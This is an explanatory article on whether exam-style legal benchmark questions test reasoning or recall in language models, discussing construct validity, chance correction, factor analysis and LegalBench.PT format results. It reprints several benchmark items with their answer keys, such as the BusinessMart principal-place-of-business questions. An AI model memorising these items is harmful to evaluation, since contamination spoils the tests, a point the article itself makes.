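# Do Exam-Style Legal Questions Test Reasoning or Recall in Language Models?

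## What closed-format legal questions are and what their scores are taken to show

In a closed-format question, the test-taker chooses from given options or marks a statement true or false. Bar examiners and law schools have long used such questions, and researchers now use them to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle law. They collect hundreds or thousands of questions with an answer key into a benchmark and report the share a model answers correctly. Scores on legal benchmarks are now high, and people disagree about what they show. A model may pick the right option by working out what the law implies for the facts, by remembering the rule or the question itself, or by picking up on something in the wording of the options.

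A small rule of American civil procedure shows what the questions look like. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, a power called diversity jurisdiction. A corporation's citizenship depends partly on where it has its "principal place of business". The Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) that this is the place from which the company's high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of mostly American law, illustrates the rule with an invented manufacturer named BusinessMart. Here is the same rule in four formats.

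| Format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | For diversity jurisdiction, where is a corporation's principal place of business? (a) Where it makes most sales. (b) Where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. (c) Where its largest factory stands. (d) Where it pays most tax. | b |
| Cloze | A corporation's principal place of business is the place from which its ____ direct, control and coordinate its activities. (a) shareholders (b) largest customers (c) high-level officers (d) outside lawyers | c |
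| Case-analysis | BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas. Its chief executive and board work at its headquarters in California. It has a factory in Florida. Where is its principal place of business? (a) Texas (b) Florida (c) California (d) Nowhere | c |
| True/false | A corporation's principal place of business is the state where it sells most of its goods. | False |

The text of a question is its stem, the correct option is its key, and a wrong option is a distractor. A cloze question is a sentence or passage with a gap, and legal benchmarks usually list options for filling it. A case-analysis question describes a situation and asks for its legal result or explanation. The four labels come from *LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025), which applied them to questions derived from Portuguese law exams.

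Someone who has memorised one sentence of *Hertz* can answer three of these questions just by recalling it. Only the case-analysis version requires the test-taker to apply the rule to facts, and even that is easy. But a question's label alone does not show how much work the question requires. An examiner could put BusinessMart's facts into a true/false statement, and many questions labelled simply "multiple-choice" open with a paragraph of facts.

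### The steps of legal reasoning

American lawyers often break legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. Guha and colleagues apply these steps to BusinessMart. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business, and the rule comes from *Hertz*. Application means identifying which facts matter under that rule. The chief executive and board matter because they are high-level officers who run the company from California, while the Texas sales and the Florida factory carry no weight. The conclusion is that the principal place of business is in California.

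The stem of a closed-format question usually states the issue, and the options list the possible conclusions, which leaves less for the test-taker to work out. The answer sheet records only a letter, so graders have to infer from it whether and how the test-taker applied the law to the facts.

LegalBench deals with this by splitting legal reasoning into types and testing each one separately. Its 162 tasks fall under six headings:

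- Issue-spotting: deciding whether facts raise a given legal question, for example whether a post on a legal-advice forum concerns public benefits.
- Rule-recall: producing or recognising a rule, such as the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court.
- Rule-conclusion: giving the outcome of some facts under a specified rule. One task supplies the test for whether the Uniform Commercial Code (a statute on the sale of goods) or the common law governs a contract, and then describes Alice selling Bob her bike.
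- Rule-application: the same tasks as rule-conclusion, except that the model must explain its answer in writing and the evaluators grade the explanation.
- Interpretation: reading a legal text, for example to find whether a contract clause gives one party a right to audit the other.
- Rhetorical-understanding: identifying what a passage of legal argument does, such as whether a sentence in a judicial opinion defines a term.

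The difference between rule-conclusion and rule-application matters most here. Guha and colleagues grade explanations separately for correctness and for analysis. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts and then gives the right outcome is correct but contains no analysis. To get credit for analysis, it must also state the inference that links the facts to the rule, which in Alice's case is that a bike is a good. A model that only picks "Uniform Commercial Code" from two options gets the same mark whether or not it made that inference.

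The benchmark's mix of tasks also affects what its overall score means. Of the 162 tasks, 112 are two-way classifications, 35 are multiple-choice, 8 involve several classes or labels, and only 7 require open-text answers. Nearly three quarters of the tasks test interpretation, often of contract clauses, while 5 test rule-recall. Every task has an answer that the benchmark's makers regard as objectively correct, which excludes cases where competent lawyers would disagree.

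### Construct validity and four routes to a correct answer

Nobody can measure legal reasoning directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, and a test score is at best an indirect sign of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. In the classic checks, scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a set of case-analysis questions measures rule application, models that do well on it should also do well on written legal problems, and its ranking of models should differ somewhat from the ranking on a quiz about the wording of statutes.

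Benchmark makers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks, on all subjects, from leading conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review also recommends separately testing any knowledge that a task requires but the benchmark is not meant to measure, and adjusting the score for it. This recommendation fits law closely.

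For closed legal questions, the explanations of a correct answer come down to four. Suppose a model picks California for BusinessMart.

It may have applied the law, taking the *Hertz* rule, finding the officers in the facts and setting the Texas sales aside.

The model may have simply recalled doctrine. Legal writing so often puts "principal place of business" next to "headquarters" that the model could answer "California" from that association alone, without weighing sales or factories.

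A model may have memorized the BusinessMart example, which has been public, with its solution, since 2023. The training text of later models could well include it. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

The model may instead have used cues in the options. The multiple-choice version in the table above has this flaw, since the correct option is by far the longest and the only one that reads like a court's holding.

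A model can combine these routes in a single answer. When the stem does not supply the rule, the model has to recall it before applying it. Recall is a legitimate part of a lawyer's skill, but a score produced by recall is not proof that the model can apply the rule.

To tell whether a model reasoned, recalled the item or used cues in the options, researchers alter the test and compare scores. If they hide the question stem, the model has little but the options to go on, so a score above chance points to cues, or possibly to memory of the item. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 38.3% of four-option questions from Ukrainian judicial exams without the stem, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Researchers can also rewrite an item with new names and facts, which removes most of the benefit of having seen the original.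 If the new facts change the correct answer, a model that repeats the original answer will be wrong.

Researchers can separate recall from application by giving the model the governing text. A model that lacked only the rule should then improve, while one that cannot use the rule should not. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without the relevant law. Small edits to the facts can also help separate the two. The answer should change if BusinessMart's board and chief executive move to Texas, but not if the factory moves to Ohio. Researchers can also ask for the statute, article or precedent behind the answer. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) pairs each of 238 Taiwanese bar questions with its governing provision, so the answer and the cited provision can be scored together.

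None of these checks is decisive on its own. A model may score lower on rewritten questions only because they are harder, and it can cite the right article from memory without using it to reach its answer.

### Correcting for chance

A raw score also includes luck. Blind guessing gets half of a balanced true/false test right but only a quarter of a four-option test, so the same percentage means different things in the two formats. Chance-corrected accuracy puts them on one scale. For accuracy *a* and *k* options it is

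(*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. The formula comes from a simple model in which a test-taker knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses evenly among all the options on the rest. Accuracy is then *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives the expression above.

Molfetta and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 82.1% on the four-option Professional Law questions of MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional subjects. Corrected for guessing, that score is (0.821 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.76. The same 82.1% on true/false statements would be about 0.64 after correction.

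The correction for guessing removes only the marks expected from blind luck. A model that can rule out two weak distractors in a four-option question has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, but the formula assumes one in four and counts the extra marks as knowledge.

### Why the format dominates, and how high the scores are

Closed-format questions are cheap to mark and leave little room for dispute over the mark. Molfetta and colleagues attribute the dominance of multiple-choice testing to its scalability, its unambiguous metrics and the ease of comparing models. Bean and colleagues note that test-takers can game multiple-choice formats, which also rarely resemble real use, while free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate. Multiple-choice questions are also in much greater supply. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, has 16,493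 multiple-choice questions from five years of official exams and 117 essay questions. Canaverde and colleagues started with long written exam answers but switched to closed questions after automatic grading proved ineffective.

Current models do well on tests of this kind. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, as of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 is first at 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, scores 80.46%, so the gain over three years is only about eight points, despite rapid progress elsewhere.

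Fewer than three points separate first place from twentieth on LegalBench, and the test set-up can change a model's score by more than that. Vals AI reports 86.04% for GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, gives it 82.3%. A one-point lead is therefore a weak reason to choose one leading model over another.

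### Applied law or stored knowledge?

Bar examiners present such questions as tests of applied law. The US National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a 200-question multiple-choice paper for would-be lawyers. According to NCBE's *About the MBE*, the exam is meant to assess how far an examinee can use legal principles and legal reasoning "to analyze given fact patterns". Chen and colleagues similarly describe the 608 four-option bar questions in their evaluation as a test of reasoning and analysis rather than recall.

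There is a good argument for treating high scores on these questions as evidence of reasoning. In a well-made fact-pattern question, each distractor is the answer a candidate would reach by misreading a fact or overlooking an exception, so someone who can recite the rule but not use it has no way to choose among the answers. When the prompt supplies the rule, as in LegalBench's rule-conclusion tasks, success depends much less on having memorised the doctrine.

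Other benchmark makers treat closed questions mainly as tests of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses four-option questions for foundational concepts, definitions, principles and classifications. It uses open questions for legal problems, with reference answers in IRAC form. Molfetta and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice tests are a proxy for recall of doctrine and do not test the open-ended argument used in legal practice.

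Results from harder tasks partly support this side. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) draws partly on LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 law exams, to conclude that performance falls sharply when a task needs several steps of reasoning rather than retrieval. If so, a high score on one-step questions is a poor predictor of performance on multi-step tasks.

Legal knowledge and the ability to apply it tend to go together. *CLaw* (2025) tested ten models on Chinese law, first on their recall of statutes and then on case reasoning, with another language model as the judge. Recall accuracy correlated strongly with the reasoning ratings, so even a pure knowledge test provides some information about reasoning. The exception was Doubao-1.5-Pro, which recalled statutes well but was worse at finding the right articles for a case than models that knew less. This is only one model, rated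 by an automated judge, but it shows that a knowledge score can be misleading about a particular system, and a buyer or regulator usually needs to evaluate a particular system.

Some of this disagreement arises because the exams ask different kinds of questions. The Colombian items are meant to test definitions, while the American bar exam presents facts for candidates to analyze. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law*, warn that sorting studies by benchmark alone hides whether an evaluation measures legal knowledge or legal reasoning. Reading twenty of a benchmark's items is often a better way to tell which it measures than relying on its title.

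Reading the questions is not enough to establish what they test in a model, however. Even if a law graduate must apply legal rules to answer a question, a model may be able to answer it another way, and NCBE wrote its statement of purpose about human examinees taking a secure exam.

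## Whether an exam that is valid for people is valid for models

Bar examiners have decades of evidence about what their multiple-choice scores indicate about human candidates, most of it from NCBE's own staff or from research that NCBE supported. That evidence applies to a language model's score only if knowing the law and being able to use it go together in models as they do in people, an assumption that people seldom state.

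### What the multiple-choice part measures in people

Kane and Mroch (2017), in *Testing Basics*, define reliability as how likely a group of candidates would be to rank in the same order if they took the test repeatedly. Case (2008), in *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores*, puts the MBE's reliability at 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency. Essays would need at least 13.5 hours of testing to match that.

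A test can measure the wrong thing consistently, so examiners also compare MBE scores with scores on the written parts of the exam. Case did this for nine jurisdictions that used two performance tests in February 2008.

| Written part | Correlation with the MBE | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Essays set by the jurisdiction | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 0.58 | 0.78 |
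| Multistate Performance Test | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The last column estimates what the correlation would be if both scores were perfectly reliable. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Squaring the result gives the proportion of variation the two scores share, which is about 61% for the MBE and the Multistate Essay Examination and 34% for the MBE and the performance test.

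Some of the remainder reflects the additional skills that the written parts test. According to The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?*, essay candidates must identify the legal issues themselves, separate relevant from irrelevant material and present a reasoned analysis. In the performance test, candidates receive the law and a file of facts, and write a document such as a memo. Its weaker link with the MBE would be expected if MBE scores depend partly on remembered rules, although the performance test also involves much more writing.

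Recordings of candidates thinking aloud give evidence about their thinking that correlations cannot. In *A Think-Aloud Approach to Understanding Performance on the Multistate Bar Examination*, Bonner recorded 25 law graduates in Arizona in 2004 as they thought aloud while answering nine retired MBE questions. The graduates then answered 39 more in silence. Bonner divided the transcripts into short segments and sorted them by the kind of thinking they showed. On average, 27% of a candidate's segments drew on legal principles, 24% went over the facts and options, and 5% used test-taking tactics such as guessing or elimination. Candidates who spent a larger share of their talk on legal principles scored higher. Those who relied more on common sense tended to score lower, and test-taking tactics had no significant effect.

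*A Substantive Process Analysis of Responses to Items* (D'Agostino and Bonner, 2012) likewise found that success on the MBE was strongly related to skill in using legal principles, and also related to a general skill in organising one's thinking.

These findings support NCBE's account of the exam, but they distinguish legal thinking from guesswork better than they distinguish applying the law from recalling it. Bonner's category for legal principles included both segments in which a candidate applied a principle to the facts and segments in which the candidate merely referred to one. The sample was also small, and Bonner picked questions that had been especially good at distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones.

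Kane and Mroch offer a different argument against test-taking skill as the explanation. MBE scores correlate with scores on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, among people who have finished law school but not among students in their first month. This suggests that a clever beginner who knows no law cannot reason or guess their way to the right answers. The argument is weaker if the beginners scored close to guessing level, because scores that depend mostly on luck would not correlate well with any other test. Bonner also notes that earlier research had not clearly shown that the MBE measures anything distinct from general reasoning.

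Kane and Mroch quote Kristin Booth Glen, a former law school dean, who said in 2015 that the bar exam "does nothing to measure lawyering skills". A common complaint is that closed-book questions reward memorising, since a practising lawyer can look up the rule. Bonner's transcripts give this some support. Errors about legal principles averaged 11, compared with 1 for errors about the facts in the question, and the errors about principles strongly predicted low scores. One candidate tried to recall a revision outline but could not remember the rules on wrongful death. In Nevada, neither MBE scores nor essay scores were closely related to how supervisors, peers and judges rated new lawyers' effectiveness.

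So even for people, a good MBE score is evidence of a mixture of remembered rules and the ability to use them.

### What the NextGen exam changes

NCBE has begun to replace the old exam with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which candidates first sat in July 2026. The redesign followed a three-year study. According to NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*, the study was meant to make sure that the exam still tests the knowledge, skills and abilities that new lawyers need in a changing profession.

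The old exam keeps multiple-choice questions, essays and performance tests in separate parts, while NextGen combines them. According to a document published by New Jersey Courts, examiners can write a set of questions about one scenario and mix formats within it. The scenarios are meant to resemble the legal problems that new lawyers meet in practice. NCBE also supplies legal materials for some topics, so candidates have less to memorise.

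Question sets that mix multiple choice with written answers would be useful in a benchmark. If a candidate picks the right option and then has to explain the same client's position in writing, the examiner can check whether the candidate understood the problem when choosing.

Washington had to scrap its first administration of the new exam, according to *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026). The evidence described above on reliability and candidates' thinking also concerns the old exam, and NCBE will have to build a similar record for the new one.

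### From passing the exam to reasoning like a lawyer

People who pass the bar exam can generally do basic legal reasoning. We can infer the same of a model that passes only if whatever connects passing with reasoning in people also connects them in models.

There are good reasons to treat a person's pass on a law exam as evidence that they can apply the law. Law students learn rules largely by working through cases and problems, so a student who knows many rules has usually practised applying them. Students also can't realistically memorise enough old questions to pass on memory alone. A model's training, however, can include far more statutes, textbooks and practice questions with worked answers than any student could read. The model could end up knowing far more law than a person who is equally skilled at applying it. It could also be very good at both knowing and applying the law, and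 a pass alone doesn't show which is the case.

Even for people, Kane and Mroch describe a pass as evidence that a candidate has reached a minimum level of some of the knowledge and skills a new lawyer needs, not as proof of competence.

The argument became famous with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of MBE questions correctly, against a human average of about 68%, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and performance tasks. They put its total at about 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used the Uniform Bar Examination. OpenAI reported a total of 298, at around the 90th percentile of test-takers.

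In a 2024 re-evaluation, Eric Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but disputed the percentile. The percentile is near 90 when measured against candidates who take the exam in February. These candidates tend to score lower, and many of them failed the previous July. The percentile is very different when measured against other groups.

| Compared with | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the written parts |
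|---|---|---|
| July candidates | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez also criticised the way the written answers had been graded, so the last column is only a rough estimate.

The gap between GPT-4's multiple-choice and written scores is better evidence on whether the exam is valid for models than the dispute over its overall percentile. Case's correlations imply that a person who beats the average on the multiple-choice part will usually beat it on the essays too, though by a smaller margin. GPT-4 beat the human average on the multiple-choice part but fell below the typical first-time candidate on the written parts. This showed that a model's multiple-choice score could overstate its standing on the rest of the exam, although many people also have uneven scores, and a model from 2023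 is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

People and models can also find different parts of the same test difficult. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models and a small group of people several psychological tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box that is known to be empty. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and their scores were nearly perfect once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in what they found easy and hard about as closely as people resembled one another. None of these tests concerned law.

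### One general factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers can also study directly whether abilities go together in models. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and use factor analysis, a method from psychology, to find a small number of hidden quantities that would explain the correlations. With a single factor *g*, a model's standardised score on benchmark *i* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

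where λᵢ, the loading, is the strength of the benchmark's link with the factor and *e*ᵢ is everything else, including measurement error. The square of the loading is the share of variation in that benchmark's scores that the factor explains.

Haznitrama and colleagues applied this method to 156 models and ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. One factor explained 75% of the total variation in scores. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), so it explains about 59% of the variation in the first and 89% in the second. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others.

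Bar candidates show a similar pattern. Bonner cites a review of MBE research that found that scores on its different subjects were very closely related. If a candidate did better in one subject than in another, the difference was more likely to be chance than a real strength. Contracts and evidence are still separate bodies of law, but candidates who prepare thoroughly tend to prepare for every subject.

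Performance across tasks may have a different common cause in models than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives several reasons why factor models built for people may not suit language models. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, which skews the sample, and the population of models changes quickly. Most importantly, a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, is known and affects performance on almost every task, so a factor that looks like general intelligence could largely reflect size.

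The thesis tests this idea on 19 language and reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and rose with model size. A revised analysis, which accounted for both model size and the way scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale, produced two large factors, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. However, a version that accounted for the levelling-off but ignored size gave almost the same split. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared mainly because of the adjustment for levelling-off, which weakens the case that model size caused it. This also means that the number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on a technical choice about how to treat the scores.

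### What makes MMLU questions hard

Benchmark totals can hide differences between questions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, took the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They used item response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In their version, the chance of a correct answer is

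*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

They then tried to predict difficulty from the text. Nine features of the stem, including its grammatical complexity and the number of names in it, explained 3.3% of the variation in difficulty. Features of the options explained 6.8%. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Questions were harder when one distractor closely resembled the key, and easier when the key resembled the stem more than the distractors did. A good examiner would want the first pattern, since a similar distractor forces the test-taker to make a fine distinction. The second is more worrying, because a model might pick such a key for its resemblance to the question.

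Paquin and Jain's evidence does not establish their conclusion that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning. They compare science and mathematics questions, which they assume need more reasoning, with all the others. The others include both law and formal logic, and they give no separate result for law. Their main test was whether the same text features make questions hard in both groups, and its strictest version gave *p* = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also warn that choosing the top 50 models by overall score would get 22% of the choices wrong for scientific work, but the figure was 14% for random groups of questions of the same size.

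Their more solid finding is that abilities on the two groups of questions were not quite the same, though they correlated at 0.965. A statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than a model with one.

### Why a general factor leaves legal reasoning open

The strong general factor does not rule out a separate ability to reason about law. None of the ten benchmarks Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed was about law, and factor analysis can find an ability only if several of the tests draw on it. Also, if each new generation of models improves at both recalling statutes and applying them, the two skills will correlate strongly across models even if they work quite differently inside any one model. This could explain the close link between statute recall and case reasoning in CLaw.

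The general factor also isn't evidence of a separate legal ability. If it explained legal scores as well as it explains the other scores, there would be little reason to think the legal scores reflect a specifically legal ability.

A better study would start with several legal benchmarks. Suppose two tests of rule application each have a loading of 0.85 on the general factor. That factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, between them. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the two tests would have something else in common, which could equally be legal reasoning, knowledge of the same doctrine, or familiarity with multiple-choice questions. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same models these tests, tests of pure recall, and tests of rule application in other formats.

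## Comparing multiple-choice, cloze, case-analysis and true/false versions of the same exams

LegalBench.PT converts one collection of written law exams into six kinds of closed question and reports how models did on each. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored between 83% and 85% on each of the multiple-choice, cloze, case-analysis and true/false sets. The formats differ in their source material and in the odds of a lucky guess, so these near-equal scores don't show that format hardly matters, or that a model that can recall the law can apply it equally well.

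### How the Lisbon exams became closed questions

Canaverde and colleagues took 341 exams from 2021 to 2024, together with their solutions, from the University of Lisbon's law faculty. Most of the exam questions asked students to analyse a case and defend a position on it. GPT-4o wrote closed questions and keys from this material by three routes:

- Short theoretical questions, such as how a federation differs from a real union of states, went to GPT-4o several at a time with their brief answers.
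- Long questions, usually about a case, went in one at a time, and GPT-4o first had to extract the problem statement.
- Where several questions shared one story, GPT-4o received the whole group. It had to extract the story and any new assumptions that later questions added.

The team then placed the story before each question based on it. GPT-4o processed every exam question twice. The second time, its input also included the questions it had already generated, because some solutions contained more points than it could cover in one pass.

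Besides the four formats already described, the team requested multiple-selection questions, in which more than one option can be right, and matching questions, in which the test-taker pairs items from two columns. They requested case-analysis questions only from the short theoretical material, so the questions labelled "case analysis" come from exam questions that mostly had no case in them. The real exam cases appear before questions with other labels.

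Filtering cut the collection from 10,951 questions to 4,723. The team deleted questions that cited laws by article number, partly because laws change, and this removed some of the questions that most purely tested recall of doctrine. They also deleted near-duplicates, found by comparing both wording and meaning. GPT-4o had made the second option the correct answer far too often, so they shuffled the options, except those that referred to other options.

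### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and 22 lawyers

A practising lawyer on the team checked 33 questions from two fields. Four (12%) had the wrong answer key, and five more (15%) needed better wording or terminology.

The team also recruited 22 Portuguese lawyers, who gave 1,183 answers to questions from ten fields. They could consult statutes, books and the internet, but not other people or language models. Most scored closer to Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, the two weakest models in the study, than to GPT-4o. Only four beat GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions.

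The lawyers often disagreed with each other, so GPT-4o may not have known more Portuguese law than lawyers with their books open. Pairs of lawyers independently answered 350 of the questions and agreed on only 62.4%. When they agreed, their answer matched the key 88.9% of the time. The 11% that didn't match is close to the 12% of keys found to be wrong in the small check.

Two of the lawyers answered 100 questions between them and got 32 wrong according to the key. The team showed them the official answers, and they commented on 13 of the 32. Seven were slips, which the lawyers attributed to answering so many questions in a row. The other six questions were ambiguous, and both the key and the lawyer's answer were defensible. If the same proportion holds for all 32, about 15 of the 100 questions were ambiguous (32 × 6/13 ≈ 14.8). This estimate is rough because it rests on six questions.

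GPT-4o might have had an advantage on questions it had written itself, especially ambiguous ones. To check, the team repeated the process in six fields with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the questions. On GPT-4o's questions, the two models scored 85.8% and 85.7%. On Claude's, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 86.2%. A model is therefore unlikely to gain a large advantage from having written the questions. The experiment would not reveal whether both models interpret ambiguous questions the same way but differently from lawyers.

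### Near-equal scores on unequal tests

The scores below date from September 2024. A second figure, where given, is the score corrected for chance, assuming four options for everything except true/false. That assumption is nearly right, since 98.2% of the questions with lettered options had four.

| Type | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 1,099 | 84.6 / 79 | 84.7 / 80 | 69.2 / 59 |
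| Cloze | 983 | 83.6 / 78 | 84.9 / 80 | 68.3 / 58 |
| Case-analysis | 89 | 84.6 / 79 | 83.7 / 78 | 72.7 / 64 |
| True/false | 1,309 | 83.3 / 67 | 81.8 / 64 | 64.4 / 29 |
| Multiple-selection | 695 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 78.4 |
| Matching | 548 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 64.8 |

For the first four types, the raw figure is balanced accuracy. For true/false questions, this is the average of a model's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones, so a model that always answers "true" gets 50% regardless of how many statements are true.

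Canaverde and colleagues saw no striking differences between the question types, but they were surprised that true/false tended to produce the lowest scores, since they had expected it to be the easiest. Correcting for chance makes the result more surprising. GPT-4o's gap between multiple-choice and true/false grows from about 1 point to 13, and Llama-3.1-8B did little better than random guessing on true/false.

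Wrong keys explain part of the gap, because they do more damage to a corrected true/false score. If 12% of the keys are wrong in every format, a flawless lawyer scores 88%. After correction that is 84 on four-option questions but only 76 on true/false. One can build this into the guessing formula. If *w* is the share of wrong keys and *p* the share of answers the test-taker knows, then

*a* = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)/*k*

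and so

*p* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − *w* − 1/*k*)

For GPT-4o this gives 95% on multiple-choice and 88% on true/false, a gap of 7 points instead of 13. The calculation assumes that wrong keys are equally common in both formats and that GPT-4o, which wrote the keys, does not repeat its mistakes when it answers.

The case-analysis score is based on only 89 questions. GPT-4o's 84.6% therefore has a margin of error of about 7.5 points in each direction, so its real ability on such questions could be well above or below its ability on the rest. The case-analysis questions also cover a different mix of law. They make up a quarter of the maritime-law questions and 19% of the energy-law questions, but only one of the 390 criminal-law questions and none of the tax questions.

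A fairer comparison would put the same problem in every format and check the reasoning as well as the answer. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, did this for school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. They gave five models 300 problems of each kind as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. Each true/false problem came in two versions, one proposing the right answer and one a wrong answer. Trained students then checked the models' written reasoning.

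On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 82.3% of the short-answer questions right. Its true/false accuracy averaged the same, with 67.7% when the proposed answer was right and 97.0% when it was wrong. The two formats are not interchangeable despite these equal totals. When the proposed answer was wrong, GPT-4o's reasoning was fully correct in only 68.3% of cases, so it could often reject a wrong answer without working out the right one.

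In law, too, a model can reject the statement that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in Florida even if it can't choose correctly between Texas and California.

Newer models can also score very differently across formats, at least in other subjects. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on 871 art-history questions in seven formats. No model kept the same rank in every format, and for ten models the best and worst formats were more than 50 points apart. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 96.5% on single-answer multiple-choice and 58.7% on true/false, but across all models the odds of a correct answer were about the same in those two formats. An average over models can therefore make two formats look alike even when a particular model scores very differently on them.

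### Partial credit

Canaverde and colleagues expected multiple-selection and matching questions to be the hardest, but the stronger models did best on them. The scoring probably accounts for some of this. For these two types they used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of chosen options that are right) and recall *R* (the share of right options that the test-taker chose):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

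One published multiple-selection question asks which of four factors can count as moral coercion in the context of marriage: death threats, financial pressure, emotional blackmail or age difference. The first three are right. A model that ticks all four by default has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.86. Ticking everything would score 0.67 if two options were right and 0.40 if only one were. An all-or-nothing rule would give the model zero in all three cases. GPT-4o's 88.6 on multiple-selection questions is therefore not on the same scale as its 84.6 on multiple-choice questions.

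Matching questions also let test-takers work out some answers by elimination. If three items pair one to one with three others, anyone who knows two of the pairs can infer the third. Yet Llama-3.1-8B scored only 64.8 on matching, compared with 78.4 on multiple-selection, under the same F1 rule, so scoring cannot fully explain the differences between formats.

F1 can inflate true/false results too. On a test where half the statements are true, a model that always answers "true" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for the true statements, which gives an F1 of 0.67. For this reason, *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a report on a model for Japanese law, uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on 3,464 items from the Japanese bar exam. MCC measures how well the model's answers correlate with the answer key, and answering "true" every time earns no credit. If half the statements are true and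 the model is equally accurate on true and false statements, MCC equals chance-corrected accuracy. The report also gives F1, but only for comparison with earlier work. It marks whole bar papers by the Ministry of Justice's rules, which award partial credit for some multi-part answers.

Scores are even harder to compare when one of the formats is free text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 0.905 on 305 closed questions and a correctness score of 0.447 on 737 free-text questions. The questions are different, and the correctness score comes from an automated measure on which a good answer should not be expected to score 1, so the gap does not show that the model loses half its knowledge when it has to write. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Gemini on the closed questions (0.859) and very slightly higher on the free-text ones (0.451).

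### What the published questions require

Corrected scores still leave open what a test-taker must do to answer. Canaverde and colleagues print an example of a case-analysis question, from constitutional law. A candidate for president of the United States receives fewer votes than an opponent but becomes president. The test-taker must choose the correct explanation:

- the electoral system is based on direct suffrage;
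- an electoral college, composed of representatives elected by each state, elects the president;
- a candidate with fewer votes cannot become president;
- the system is based on the proportionality of votes.

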